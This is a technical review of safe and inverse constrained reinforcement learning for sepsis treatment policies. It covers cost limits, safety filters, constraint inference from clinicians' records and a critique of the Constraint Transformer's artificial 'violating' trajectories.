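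*C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) builds on implicit Q-learning, which estimates values without evaluating treatments that are missing from the data. The policy takes the cost limit as an input, so one trained policy can serve several limits. Discounting makes later costs count for less. With a discount factor of 0.7, ten windows that cost 1 each add up to about 3.2 instead of 10. *C2IQL* therefore reconstructs the undiscounted total and applies the limit to that.

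Liu, Li and Zhang report higher rewards than earlier methods, with costs within the limit, on the simulated robot and self-driving car tasks from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the premise that conditioning on requests alone doesn't reliably produce a good balance between reward and cost, so it adds a Lagrangian-style cost penalty to a CDT-type model while keeping the limit adjustable.

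### Checking each decision at the time of use

All these methods aim to control the total cost rather than each decision. A filter can also check each recommendation just before it reaches the patient and replace any that breaks a rule. In the three-dose example with κ = 0.6, a filter that rejects any dose with a cost above 0.6 would replace every high dose with a medium one. This would change half the decisions, lower the average cost from 0.6 to 0.2 and reduce the reward from 1.8 to 1.6.

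Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used both approaches on ICU-Sepsis, a simulated task built from MIMIC-III. They took four rules from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines. During training, they combined implicit Q-learning with constraint-penalised Q-learning (CPQ). *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that CPQ treats out-of-distribution actions as unsafe. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) found that, in simulated tasks, CPQ was usually safe but often gave up a good deal of reward.

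Even so, the trained policy had a violation rate of 22.88%, the lowest of the methods Zhang and Mi compared. The filter changed about 21% of the policy's decisions and cut the violation rate to 0.41%. This is a fall of about 98%, slightly more than the 97.2% they state. The experiment is good evidence that a policy trained under a limit can still commit many individual violations, which a filter can catch. It is weaker evidence that patients benefit, because the violation rate measures compliance with the same rules the filter enforces. The simulated survival rate of 78.4% is for the unfiltered policy, and the filter changed enough decisions that the filtered policy needs its own estimate.

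A filter applied after training can also disrupt a planned sequence of treatments. Suppose a policy withholds fluid early and relies on a large vasopressor dose later. If the filter blocks that dose, the patient gets neither treatment in time. A policy trained with the limit can learn to work within it, for instance by starting a moderate dose earlier. The two approaches therefore work best together, provided developers evaluate the combination.

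A filter could use a learned cost instead of guideline rules, and its threshold could then depend on the patient's history. Fang and colleagues' cost only partly suits this. A filter could compute the raw score of each time window, which depends on the history up to that point, but not the score's weight in the total, which depends on the whole stay, including windows that haven't happened yet.

### What number should the limit be?

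A hand-written cost can have a clear unit. In the robot tasks, each step costs 1 if the robot breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so the default limit of 10 allows ten steps that break a rule. Learned costs have no such unit. According to the survey, some methods define the cost as 1 − φ and others as −log φ, where φ is the estimated probability that a treatment is safe.

The choice between 1 − φ and −log φ as the cost can change which policies are acceptable. With 1 − φ, ten doses that are each 90% likely to be safe cost 1.0 in total, and one dose that is only 1% likely to be safe costs 0.99, so they count as about equally bad. With −log φ, the costs are 1.05 and 4.6. If a limit of 2 applied to each stay, it would permit the 1% dose under the first definition and rule it out under the second.

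Fang and colleagues list a cost limit of 10 for BCQ-Lagrangian and COptiDICE in sepsis without explaining the number, and they state no target cost for CDT. Each stay has at most ten windows. If the limit applies to the plain total over a stay, it hardly restrains a policy trained with their hand-written cost, because even a vasopressor dose above 1 in all ten windows would total exactly 10. Their learned cost is roughly a weighted average of window scores that have no fixed maximum, so a limit of 10 could be strict or have no effect. Any comparison of the two costs under these methods may therefore partly reflect how strict the limit was for each.

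A more defensible starting point for the limit κ is the clinicians' own average cost, measured on stays not used in training. In the example, clinicians who gave the three doses to 40%, 50% and 10% of patients had an average cost of 0.2 and an average reward of 1.4. With κ = 0.2, the policy that always gives the medium dose has an average reward of 1.6 at the same cost. The unit of cost doesn't matter, because multiplying every cost by ten also multiplies the limit by ten. This choice assumes that the clinicians' average level of danger was acceptable and that future patients will be about as sick as those in the records.

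Developers could also train or request policies at several limits and show clinicians the resulting doses. Clinicians know how to judge doses for recognisable patients, and they wouldn't have to decide whether 0.2 or 10 is a safe amount of cost. In the example, raising κ from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.6 to the reward, while raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 adds only 0.4, so 0.2 is a natural place to stop.

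## How can a constraint be inferred from what experts do?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a constraint when experts avoid an option that would have earned more reward, because something other than the reward must have ruled it out. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to a goal, but a lion occupies it in the real world, and the simulator where the program trains has no lion. A program rewarded for speed takes the lower bridge. If it also has records of an expert taking the longer way round, it can learn to avoid the lower bridge, even if those records don't mention the lion or include any attacks. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) applies the same idea to collision avoidance for a quadcopter.

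A treatment that experts avoid can be inferred to carry an extra cost only if it would have earned them more reward. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. Let V(s) be the return experts get from state s with their usual decisions, and Q(s, a) the return if they give treatment a once and then carry on as usual. If experts never give treatment a even though Q(s, a) is above V(s), then it must lead to a higher expected cost than their usual treatment, because otherwise they would have done better by giving it. If Q(s, a) is no higher than V(s), the reward already explains their choice, and treatment a gets no extra cost.

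A huge vasopressor dose that doesn't improve the SOFA score could therefore get no extra cost, however dangerous it is. With accurate value estimates, a reward-seeking policy wouldn't choose that dose anyway, but offline learning tends to overestimate the value of rare treatments, and then nothing would stop the policy from choosing it.

The argument also requires the reward to be known. If a dose works less well than the assumed reward implies, clinicians may avoid it for that reason alone, and the method will wrongly infer a safety constraint.

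### Alternating between a policy and a constraint

Most methods repeat two steps. They find the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint, then compare its behaviour with the experts' and tighten the constraint where the two differ. Liu and colleagues show this on a grid where a program looks for the shortest path from a start to a goal. With no constraint, the program goes straight to the goal. The expert took a detour, so the program forbids the part of the direct path that the expert avoided. It then finds the shortest path around that area. This path still differs from the expert's, so the program forbids another area, and it continues in this way until the two paths match.

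In the three-dose example, where the low, medium and high doses earn rewards of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.0, a policy with no constraint always gives the high dose. If clinicians always gave the medium dose, the program would need only one round to forbid the high dose and switch the policy to the medium one.

Different constraints can explain the same expert behaviour. Liu and colleagues draw one expert path with three different forbidden regions, each of which explains the path equally well. A program could even forbid everything the expert never did, which would reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly but leave no room to improve on it. Most methods therefore select the smallest constraint that explains the data.

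### How strong is the evidence?

A missing treatment could also be a coincidence. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the strength of the evidence with the maximum entropy model, which assumes that experts usually choose well but not perfectly. It gives each trajectory τ the probability

P(τ) = exp(β · R(τ)) / Z

R(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory, and β measures how closely experts pursue reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. Z is the sum of exp(β · R(τ)) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those with the same expected reward, so using it requires the fewest other assumptions.

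Now forbid a set C of combinations of state and treatment. Trajectories that contain any of them get a probability of zero, and Z shrinks to Z(C), the sum over the trajectories that remain. If D is a set of N independent expert trajectories τ₁ to τ_N, its likelihood is

P(D | C) = ∏ᵢ exp(β · R(τᵢ)) · 1[τᵢ avoids C] / Z(C)ᴺ

where ∏ᵢ means multiplying over all N trajectories, and 1[τᵢ avoids C] is 1 if trajectory i contains nothing forbidden and 0 otherwise. The rewards are fixed, so C matters only through this indicator and through Z(C). If a single recorded trajectory breaks the constraint, the whole product is zero. If none does, forbidding C multiplies the likelihood by

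(Z / Z(C))ᴺ = 1 / (1 − p)ᴺ

where p is the probability that an unconstrained expert would have produced a forbidden trajectory. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that rules out as much expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the experts did.

For the three doses with β = 1, the exponentials of the rewards are 2.72, 4.95 and 7.39, which add up to 15.06. Unconstrained clinicians should choose the high dose 7.39/15.06, or about 49%, of the time. Without a ban, the chance that ten recorded choices never include the high dose is about 0.12%. With a ban, Z falls from 15.06 to 7.67, which makes the same ten choices about 850 times more likely.

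The factor depends heavily on β, which nobody observes directly. It is only 58 at β = 0 and about 700,000 at β = 3. Scobee and Sastry leave β out of their later formulas and assume that the scale of the reward accounts for it. The coefficients in a reward such as the SOFA formula are a matter of choice, so that choice would partly determine how strong the evidence for a constraint appears.

Maximizing the likelihood alone can also lead to too many bans. Suppose all ten choices were the medium dose. After the program bans the high dose, banning the low dose too makes the data another 79 times more likely, although nothing suggests that the low dose is dangerous. Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, starting with the one that explains the most. Liu and colleagues penalize the number of forbidden combinations.

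Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on people walking around an obstacle. They first estimated the walkers' reward from recordings made in the empty space, and then inferred the obstacle from later recordings. Hospitals have no equivalent of the first recordings, which would be records of clinicians treating sepsis without regard to safety.

### Replacing the list of bans with a neural network

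A program can't test every combination of 48 patient indicators and two continuous doses. Anwar and colleagues therefore train a neural network φ(s, a) to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether treatment a is allowed in state s. The cost is 1 − φ. For a whole trajectory, φ(τ) is the product of the values at each step, and it replaces the indicator in the likelihood. Taking the logarithm and dividing by N gives

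L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [β · R(τᵢ) + log φ(τᵢ)] − log Σ_τ exp(β · R(τ)) · φ(τ)

where θ stands for the adjustable weights of the network. The first sum runs over the expert trajectories and the second over all possible trajectories (with continuous doses, it becomes an integral).

To improve the network, the program needs the gradient ∇L, the direction in which changing θ raises the likelihood fastest. The rewards don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the first part. The gradient of the second part is

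Σ_τ exp(β · R(τ)) · φ(τ) · ∇log φ(τ) / Σ_τ exp(β · R(τ)) · φ(τ)

This is an average of ∇log φ(τ) that weights each trajectory by its probability under the current constraint. The program can estimate it by training a policy under that constraint and generating M trajectories from it, written τ̂₁ to τ̂_M:

∇L ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ∇log φ(τᵢ) − (1/M) Σⱼ ∇log φ(τ̂ⱼ)

The first term raises the estimated permissibility of the experts' treatments, and the second lowers it for the current policy's treatments. The terms cancel where the policy and the experts give the same treatments equally often. The cost therefore rises only where the policy gives a treatment more often than the experts do. This is the same comparison as in the grid, but made with a network instead of a map.

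Retraining the policy after every small change to the network would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse trajectories from an older policy for several updates and reweight them to correct for the change in the constraint. They stop these updates when the old and new policies differ too much. They also add a penalty that pulls φ towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. The method still has to run each new policy in a simulator to generate trajectories, which isn't possible with hospital records alone.

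If the policy gives a safe treatment that the experts also gave, one term pushes its cost down while the other pushes it up. This slows training and can leave safe treatments with too high a cost. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Peng and Billard that selects the generated data that most reliably breaks the constraint, then trains the network only on that and the experts' data.

### When experts sometimes break the rule

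Scobee and Sastry's method can learn only hard constraints, which every recorded trajectory must respect. If one of the ten clinicians' choices was the high dose, the data would have zero likelihood under a ban on that dose. The physicians in Fang and colleagues' data occasionally gave vasopressor doses above 0.9. A few of those patients may have been in such severe shock that the dose was right, and other entries may be mistakes, but any one of these records would rule out a general ban on doses that high.

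A penalty can accommodate the exception by subtracting an amount w from the high dose's reward instead of banning the dose. The gradient of the average log-likelihood with respect to w is the share of high doses that the model predicts minus the share in the data. It starts at 0.49 − 0.10, which is positive, so w rises until the two shares match, at about 2.16. The ten choices are then about 34 times as likely as without the penalty. This is much weaker evidence than the factor of 850, but one patient given the high dose no longer reduces the factor to zero.

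Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, learn a cost for a soft constraint, with the limit κ set in advance. Starting with an empty collection of policies, they alternate two steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost is at most κ, and add it to the collection.
2. Choose the cost function that makes the cheapest policy in the collection as expensive as possible, while keeping the experts' average cost at or below κ.

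Each round raises the cost of the policies found so far above the limit, unless they behave like the experts. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the process ends with the experts' policy, assuming no other policy earns the same expected reward.

Suppose clinicians gave the low, medium and high doses to 40%, 50% and 10% of patients, and the cost limit κ is 0.2. The first policy always gives the high dose. The second step raises the cost of that dose to 2, which brings the clinicians' average cost to the limit, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The next policy also gives the high dose to 10% of patients, but it gives everyone else the medium dose, so its average reward is 1.64, compared with the clinicians' 1.4. Because this policy never gives the low dose, which clinicians gave to 40% of patients, the method then raises the cost of the medium dose. If the low dose costs nothing, the clinicians' mixture is optimal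 only when the medium dose costs 0.3 and the high dose costs 0.5.

The medium dose is now more than half as "dangerous" as the high dose, only because clinicians sometimes gave less. This is partly because the example treats all patients as identical. A cost that depends on the patient's condition could reflect the fact that the low doses went to patients who needed less. But doctors also differ from one another, and a method that assumes experts are exactly optimal has to turn those differences into costs. The maximum entropy model can attribute some of the differences to imperfect choice.

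In practice, Gaurav and colleagues relax the second step of the method. They raise the average cost of a weighted mixture of the earlier policies, instead of the lowest cost among those policies. This is easier to compute, but the proof no longer applies. They report that the method still converged in their experiments. To limit the overlap problem, they give less weight to generated trajectories that resemble the experts'. They also use a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit instead of the Lagrangian method, which tended to oscillate. They tested this on simulated robots and highway driving data, but not on patients.

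### When the outcome depends on chance

The trajectory formula assumes that a treatment always has the same result for patients in the same state. In intensive care, two similar patients can receive the same dose and only one may recover. Scoring whole trajectories by their reward would partly treat that recovery as the doctor's choice.

Suppose treatment A always earns a reward of 1, while treatment B earns 3 if the patient recovers, which happens one time in ten, and 0 otherwise. B's average reward is 0.3. With β = 1, the trajectory formula gives weights of 2.72 to A, 20.09 to B with recovery and 1 to B without it, so it predicts that experts choose B 89% of the time. Clinicians who choose A for its higher average reward would then appear to be avoiding some hidden danger in B.

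Using causal entropy instead of the entropy of whole trajectories fixes this. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in each decision, given what the doctor knew at the time. The model then weights each treatment by the exponential of its expected return. In the example, the weights are exp(1) for A and exp(0.3) for B, so B's predicted share drops to 33%. According to Liu and colleagues, Baert and colleagues combined causal entropy with a neural network like φ in 2023, so that the method also works for continuous states and actions. The gradient keeps the same form, contrasting the experts with the current policy.

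### Could ordinary inverse reinforcement learning do the job?

Inverse reinforcement learning is older than constraint inference and infers the entire reward from experts' behaviour, without assuming that part of it is known. Its results are even more ambiguous, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. Its clinical use also came earlier. In 2019, Yu and colleagues used it to infer rewards from clinicians' recorded decisions in sepsis treatment and mechanical ventilation. A reward learned this way can reflect clinicians' caution, but like any single reward, it doesn't separate benefit from danger.

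In a 2024 paper, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a separate method for learning constraints is an unnecessary complication. Methods with a Lagrangian penalty have to solve three nested problems. With π_E for the experts' policy, and R(π), C(π) and λ as in the previous section, they look for

max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of [ R(π_E) − λ · C(π_E) ] − [ R(π) − λ · C(π) ]

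The innermost step finds the policy that outperforms the experts by the largest margin. The outer steps then change the cost and its weight to reduce that margin, which reaches zero when no policy outperforms the experts.

Hugessen and colleagues point out that λ and the cost appear only as a product, so costs of 0.2 and 1.0 with λ = 2 have the same effect as costs of 0.4 and 2.0 with λ = 1. If the program can multiply its cost function by any positive number, it doesn't need λ. It can learn the product directly and subtract it from the known reward, which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known. This requires a network whose output has no fixed maximum, which rules out networks like φ, whose output stays between 0 and 1. Hugessen and colleagues use a network without a maximum and penalise any cost it assigns to the experts' trajectories.

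On five simulated robot tasks, the full version of Hugessen and colleagues' method earned significantly more reward before the first violation than an implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method. It also broke the constraint less often on three of four summary measures. In one task, they mixed unsafe trajectories into the expert data, up to 80% of the total. Both methods still had almost no violations, and the new method's advantage in reward was statistically clear only when 20% of the trajectories were unsafe. But the two methods used different algorithms to train their policies, and results varied a lot between runs, so Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that their approach is always better.

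A follow-up, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, tested the approach on small self-driving cars. The program was given the goal of driving fast and had to learn from expert drives to keep to the right-hand lane. On the larger simulated track, the resulting policy spent nearly twice as much time in the correct lane as a policy trained only for speed. Two other policies, one with a hand-designed reward and one with a reward learned entirely from experts, kept to the lane better than the policy with the learned correction, but they hardly moved and were worse drivers overall.

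Yue and colleagues accept that the simpler approach learns more efficiently. Their upper limit on the number of samples needed is larger for learning a separate cost, by a factor that includes 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. That term is about 11 when γ is 0.7 and 10,000 when it is 0.99. These are worst-case limits for small problems with a finite list of states, so they don't predict how many more patients a hospital would need. The extra samples are used to estimate which avoided treatments would have earned more reward than the experts' own.

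They object that a learned correction to the reward is a fixed penalty, which a larger reward can outweigh when the situation changes, as in the example of the two routes in the previous section. Yue and colleagues tested this on four grids. After training, they raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubled the chance of a random move from 5% to 10%. Policies with the learned correction then entered forbidden areas, while policies with a separately learned cost stayed out of them.

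For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues also prove that the learned cost keeps a policy away from combinations of state and action that were forbidden in the old setting and are still forbidden in the new one. The guarantee doesn't cover soft constraints, which clinical data require. With soft constraints, a learned cost still works better than a correction when the reward changes, but it isn't guaranteed to keep a policy safe.

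*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) finds that methods for inferring constraints from expert behavior recover a set that includes both the failures and the states from which failure is no longer avoidable. For example, experts avoid driving at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall, just as they avoid hitting it, because the car can't stop in time. The size of this set depends on the car's brakes. A constraint learned from patients would likewise depend on how those patients respond to treatment, so it could be wrong if reused for a population that responds differently.

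The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Hugessen and colleagues also say that the learned function should serve as a constraint in a new task, with λ adjusted again. The grid experiments don't test that proposal, since they carried the correction over as a fixed penalty. A developer could learn the cost by the simpler method and then set the limit at the clinicians' average cost. The choice between a constraint and a fixed penalty matters most when a hospital changes the reward, for instance from SOFA scores to survival.

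## How is a cost learned from hospital records alone?

Methods for learning a constraint usually compare experts' trajectories with those of a policy that earns more reward by breaking the constraint. Hospital records contain only the clinicians' trajectories, and nobody can run the other policy on patients to collect its trajectories.

Fang and colleagues train a model on the clinicians' records and use it to generate artificial hospital stays in which treatment aims for an excessive reward. They call these stays violating trajectories. Their cost network, the Constraint Transformer, then learns to give the artificial stays a high cost and the real ones a low cost. Calling the artificial stays "violating" is an assumption, because nobody checked whether their treatments would harm a patient.

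### Including the patient's history

A transformer is a neural network for sequences. For each position, it calculates how relevant other positions are and combines their information accordingly, which is called attention. In the Constraint Transformer, each four-hour window provides two inputs, the state and the treatment, which share a marker for their place in the stay. The transformer is "causal", which means that each position can use only itself and earlier ones. The term refers to order in time, not to cause and effect. For window t, the transformer outputs a list of numbers, dₜ, that summarises the stay up to and including that window's treatment.

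If clinicians gave doses of 0.1 and 0.6 to two patients in the same current state, a cost function learned without the patients' histories could only rate both doses as acceptable in that state. One learned with the histories can rate 0.6 as acceptable for a patient whose dose has risen gradually because smaller doses failed, but unusual for one who has just started treatment.

History is also needed to detect sudden changes. The 48 state indicators that Fang and colleagues list for sepsis don't include the previous vasopressor dose, although the SOFA score partly reflects it. A cost based only on the current state and dose could therefore hardly distinguish between a steady dose of 0.9 and a jump from 0.1 to 0.9.

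The drawback is that histories vary far more than single states do. Almost no two patients have the same history, so the network has to generalise from stays that are only partly similar.

### From window costs to a cost for the whole stay

A further attention layer turns each summary dₜ into three things: a step cost cₜ, a query qₜ and a key kₜ. The step cost is a single number. The query and key are lists of numbers that determine how much weight each window gets. For a stay of T windows, the total cost is

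C(τ) = Σₜ wₜ · cₜ

wₜ = (1/T) Σᵢ [ exp(⟨qᵢ, kₜ⟩) / Σⱼ exp(⟨qᵢ, kⱼ⟩) ]

where ⟨qᵢ, kₜ⟩ is the dot product of the two lists, which is larger when they match more closely. For each window i, the fraction in brackets divides a total weight of 1 among all the windows of the stay. The formula then averages these divisions. Suppose a stay has three windows with step costs of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and the weights come out as 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The total is 0.04 + 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.66, compared with 0.50 if all windows counted equally.

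Fang and colleagues took the idea from Kim and colleagues' 2023 model of human preferences. They use it to pick out the moments that matter most, so that one dangerous decision isn't obscured by nine ordinary ones.

Each step cost depends only on the past, but its weight depends on the whole stay. Suppose a patient receives a vasopressor dose of 0.6 in the third window. The step cost c₃ depends on what had happened by then, while its weight w₃ also depends on how well the third window's key matches the queries of later windows. The weight may rise if the patient deteriorates in the eighth window, or fall if the patient recovers. The same decision, made with the same information, can therefore contribute differently to the total depending on what happened afterward.

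This is useful for reviewing a completed stay. During the stay, software could only calculate provisional weights from the windows so far, and they would change every four hours. In the three-window example, if the first two windows keep their relative weights, their provisional weights are 0.25 and 0.75 before the third window arrives, and the provisional total is 0.725. The third window then adds a step cost of 0.4, but the total falls to 0.66.

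The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) subtracts each cost from the amount still allowed, which relies on the fact that an ordinary running total of positive costs can't fall. Fang and colleagues write the limit as a discounted sum of step costs, but their algorithm trains the policy with the total C(τ), and they don't explain how they reconcile the two.

Using the step costs alone would avoid the problem, but training directly controls only their weighted total. A window with a weight near zero can therefore have almost any step cost with little effect on that total. A warning system based on raw step costs would need its own test.

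### A model of doctors and a model of patients

The generator consists of a policy model, which predicts the treatment, and a world model, which predicts how the patient responds. The two models share a causal transformer, and Fang and colleagues train both on the clinicians' records.

At each window, the generator receives the recent states and treatments together with the return-to-go, R̂ₜ, which is the sum of rewards from that window to the end of the stay. The program can calculate this sum exactly for a recorded stay because the record covers the whole stay.

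The policy model outputs a normal distribution over doses. Training minimises the average of

−log π(aₜ | oₜ) − α · H(π(· | oₜ))

where oₜ stands for the recent history and return-to-go, aₜ is the clinician's treatment and H is the entropy of the distribution. The first term is small when the model gives the clinician's treatment a high probability. The entropy term favours a wider spread of doses, which discourages the model from memorising the records and makes its samples more varied. (Fang and colleagues write the weight α as λ.)

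The world model minimises the squared error of its predictions r̃ₜ and s̃ₜ₊₁:

(rₜ − r̃ₜ)² + (sₜ₊₁ − s̃ₜ₊₁)²

A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average outcome. If half of a group of similar patients improve to a SOFA score of 4 and the other half deteriorate to 12, the best single prediction is 8, which matches none of them. Artificial patients may therefore change more smoothly than real ones.

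To generate a violating trajectory, the program takes a real patient's first state and sets the return-to-go to a high target. The policy model proposes a treatment, and the world model predicts the reward and the next state. The program subtracts the predicted reward from the target,

R̂ₜ₊₁ = R̂ₜ − r̃ₜ

and repeats the process until the stay has ten windows. Fang and colleagues reason that demanding more reward than clinicians achieved pushes the policy model to break the rules that held the clinicians back.

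That is plausible for a policy that searches for reward, but this policy model imitates clinicians. If asked for a high return, it could copy the treatment of mildly ill patients, as may have happened with the hand-written cost, and give doses that are too *low* for a patient in severe shock. This would also be dangerous, but the method was meant to correct a different failure.

Fang and colleagues cite the CDT paper as evidence that such models can generate data with violations, but the data in that paper contained far more violations to imitate than clinicians' records do.

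### Training the cost network

With θ for the adjustable weights of the cost network, τᵥ for violating trajectories and τₑ for expert ones, the gradient is

∇L(θ) = average of ∇log C(τᵥ) − average of ∇log C(τₑ)

Following this gradient raises the cost of violating trajectories and lowers the cost of expert trajectories. It resembles the gradient of the general likelihood, except that the cost replaces the estimated permissibility and the signs are reversed, since a higher cost means lower permissibility.

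Because training compares the logarithms of costs, it determines how many times larger the costs of violating trajectories are than those of expert trajectories, but not the size of either. Suppose every violating trajectory has a cost of 0.6 and every expert trajectory a cost of 0.3. Training increases the difference log 0.6 − log 0.3, which is about 0.69. If the network multiplied all its costs by ten, the difference would still be 0.69. The cost limit of 10 that Fang and colleagues set for two of their methods is therefore even harder to interpret.

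The formula also has no built-in stopping point. The network can keep increasing the ratio by pushing the experts' costs closer to zero, so the length of training partly determines how far apart the groups end up. Fang and colleagues use 30,000 updates with a very small step size.

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train the policy model and the world model on the clinicians' records.
2. Draw first states from the records and generate violating trajectories from them.
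3. Draw a batch of expert trajectories and a batch of violating ones.
4. Update the cost network with the gradient above.
5. Update the treatment policy so that it maximises reward within the cost limit, using a method such as CDT.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5.

The generator is trained only once, before the loop begins, and the treatment policy from step 5 never supplies violating trajectories. In the usual method, these trajectories come from the current policy, so any new dangerous treatment it finds soon gets a higher cost.

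The Constraint Transformer's generator does not change during training, so its trajectories never become more like the experts'. If the treatment policy finds a dangerous dose that the generator never produced, nothing in training raises the cost of that dose. In effect, the cost network is a classifier that tells real hospital stays from generated ones. The simpler design does make training manageable, and Fang and colleagues needed five to six hours in total on three graphics cards to train the cost network and the policy.

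### How good are the artificial stays?

In one of several tests of the generator, Fang and colleagues measured the distance between generated and real stays to choose the length of the trajectories. The average error per window fell as the trajectories grew longer, while the error in the last state levelled off. They settled on a range of 10 to 15 windows and used 10. A small distance suggests that the generator can reproduce ordinary care, but it gives little information about the world model's accuracy after a dangerous dose, because the records contain few real outcomes to compare with.

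Fang and colleagues also checked whether the generated values were within the legal range. For most variables, more than 99% were. For gender and readmission, only 60 to 70% were, which they attribute to the weak connection between these two variables and the others. Both are fixed during a stay, but the world model predicts them again in every window. Copying them from the first state would have solved the problem.

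Checking whether each variable is within its allowed range doesn't detect implausible combinations. For example, a blood pressure and a heart rate can each be within range but never occur together in a patient receiving a given dose.

The generated doses were also mostly within the legal range, and only occasionally inappropriate for the patient's state. Fang and colleagues conclude from a comparison of the penalties for generated and expert data that the generator can produce violating data. But those penalties come from the cost function, which was trained to make them differ.

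Finally, they varied the target reward and evaluated each resulting policy. They took equal numbers of patients who survived and who died, picked the half whose recorded doses were closest to the policy's, and calculated the share of survivors in that half.

| Target reward | Fluids | Vasopressor | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 58.8% | 54.3% |
| 5 | 52.5% | 58.8% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 52.3% | 56.9% | 55.0% |
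| 40 | 52.1% | 56.8% | 55.8% |
| 50 | 52.0% | 57.4% | 55.1% |

The results barely depend on the target. Fang and colleagues see an improvement that levels off at higher targets, but the combined figure varies by only 1.5 points, less than its standard deviation of about 1.8, and the vasopressor figure is slightly lower at high targets than at low ones.

The targets are also puzzling if they use the same scale as the reward formula, because a target of 1 is less than an ordinary recovery earns and no patient could reach 10, 40 or 50. A patient who starts with a SOFA score of 8, improves by one point per window until reaching 3 and then stays there earns about 2.2 over ten windows. Dropping from 8 to 0 in the first window would earn 3.6. Even a patient with the worst possible score, 24, who recovered completely within four hours would earn only 6.8.

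An excessive target is supposed to cause the violations, so a target of 1 should have produced far fewer of them than a target of 50, and a noticeably different cost function. The similar results could mean that the generated stays hardly change with the target. They could also mean that the stays change but the difference has little effect on the policy. That would be reassuring about the choice of target but would cast doubt on how much the violating data contribute.

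### Danger, or signs of artificial data?

The cost network could learn something useful from occasional violations even if most of the generated treatments are ordinary. Suppose extreme doses make up 2% of windows in real stays and 10% in generated ones. Ordinary doses then appear at similar rates in both groups, so the upward and downward pressure on their cost nearly cancels out. Extreme doses are five times as common in the generated stays, so their cost rises.

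The method's main weakness is that training rewards any feature that separates the two groups of trajectories, whether or not it is related to harm. No one has confirmed that any violating trajectory is harmful. The only certain difference is that one group came from patients and the other from a neural network.

A network might be able to tell artificial stays from real ones by gender alone. In a ten-window stay, the first state is real and the other nine are generated. If each generated gender value had a 65% chance of being legal, independently of the others, only about 2% of artificial stays would have legal values throughout, and the network could identify nearly all of them without using the doses. The errors within a stay are probably related, so the true share may be well above 2%. Even so, a value that is wrong a third of the time is a much clearer signal than an occasional inappropriate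 dose. The unusually smooth course of artificial patients could also help the network identify them.

There is evidence that the network learned to do more than detect invalid gender values, which would give all real patients about the same cost. Fang and colleagues report that, among real patients, the cost rises with signs of severe illness. But a network that had learned to recognise unusual stays would also give very sick patients a high cost, whatever treatment they received.

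A control experiment could help separate these explanations. The generator can produce stays with an ordinary target, such as the return that each patient actually achieved. If the cost network rated these stays nearly as high as the violating trajectories, it would mainly be detecting artificial data. The experiment with different targets was similar, but its results cover only the final policies, not the costs of the generated stays. Clinicians could also provide the confirmation that the method lacks by judging a mixed sample of real and generated treatments without knowing which were which.

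### Finding violations in recorded data

Other researchers have tried to do without a generator. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) uses recorded behaviour that earns more reward than the experts did. Its method, ICSDICE, estimates what such "superior" behaviour would look like and infers the constraint from it, favouring constraints that forbid as little as possible.

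ICSDICE uses recorded steps, so it avoids the telltale errors of a generator, but the records must include behaviour that may break the constraint. According to *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, the ICSDICE benchmark provides 50,000 expert steps and 200,000 steps from worse policies in each of five simulated robot tasks, none of which is clinical.

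A hospital has no obvious equivalent of the 200,000 steps. It could use the stays of patients who died, but many of them were already the sickest and received good care. Treating their stays as violations would make intensive treatment look dangerous because the sickest patients received it. It would be better to have experts label poor treatment case by case, but that would be slow and would lose much of the advantage of learning from existing records.

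### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, don't try to recover a cost at all. Their Q-learning method, SafeQIL, trains a network to estimate the probability p that a state belongs to the expert demonstrations. The reward for each step is then

p · (task reward) + (1 − p) · log p

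With a task reward of 1, a state that almost certainly resembles the demonstrations (p = 0.9) receives 0.89, while an unfamiliar one (p = 0.1) receives −1.97. The method also discourages the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state from exceeding that of a matching demonstrated step. A policy can still recover because actions that lead back to familiar states have higher values.

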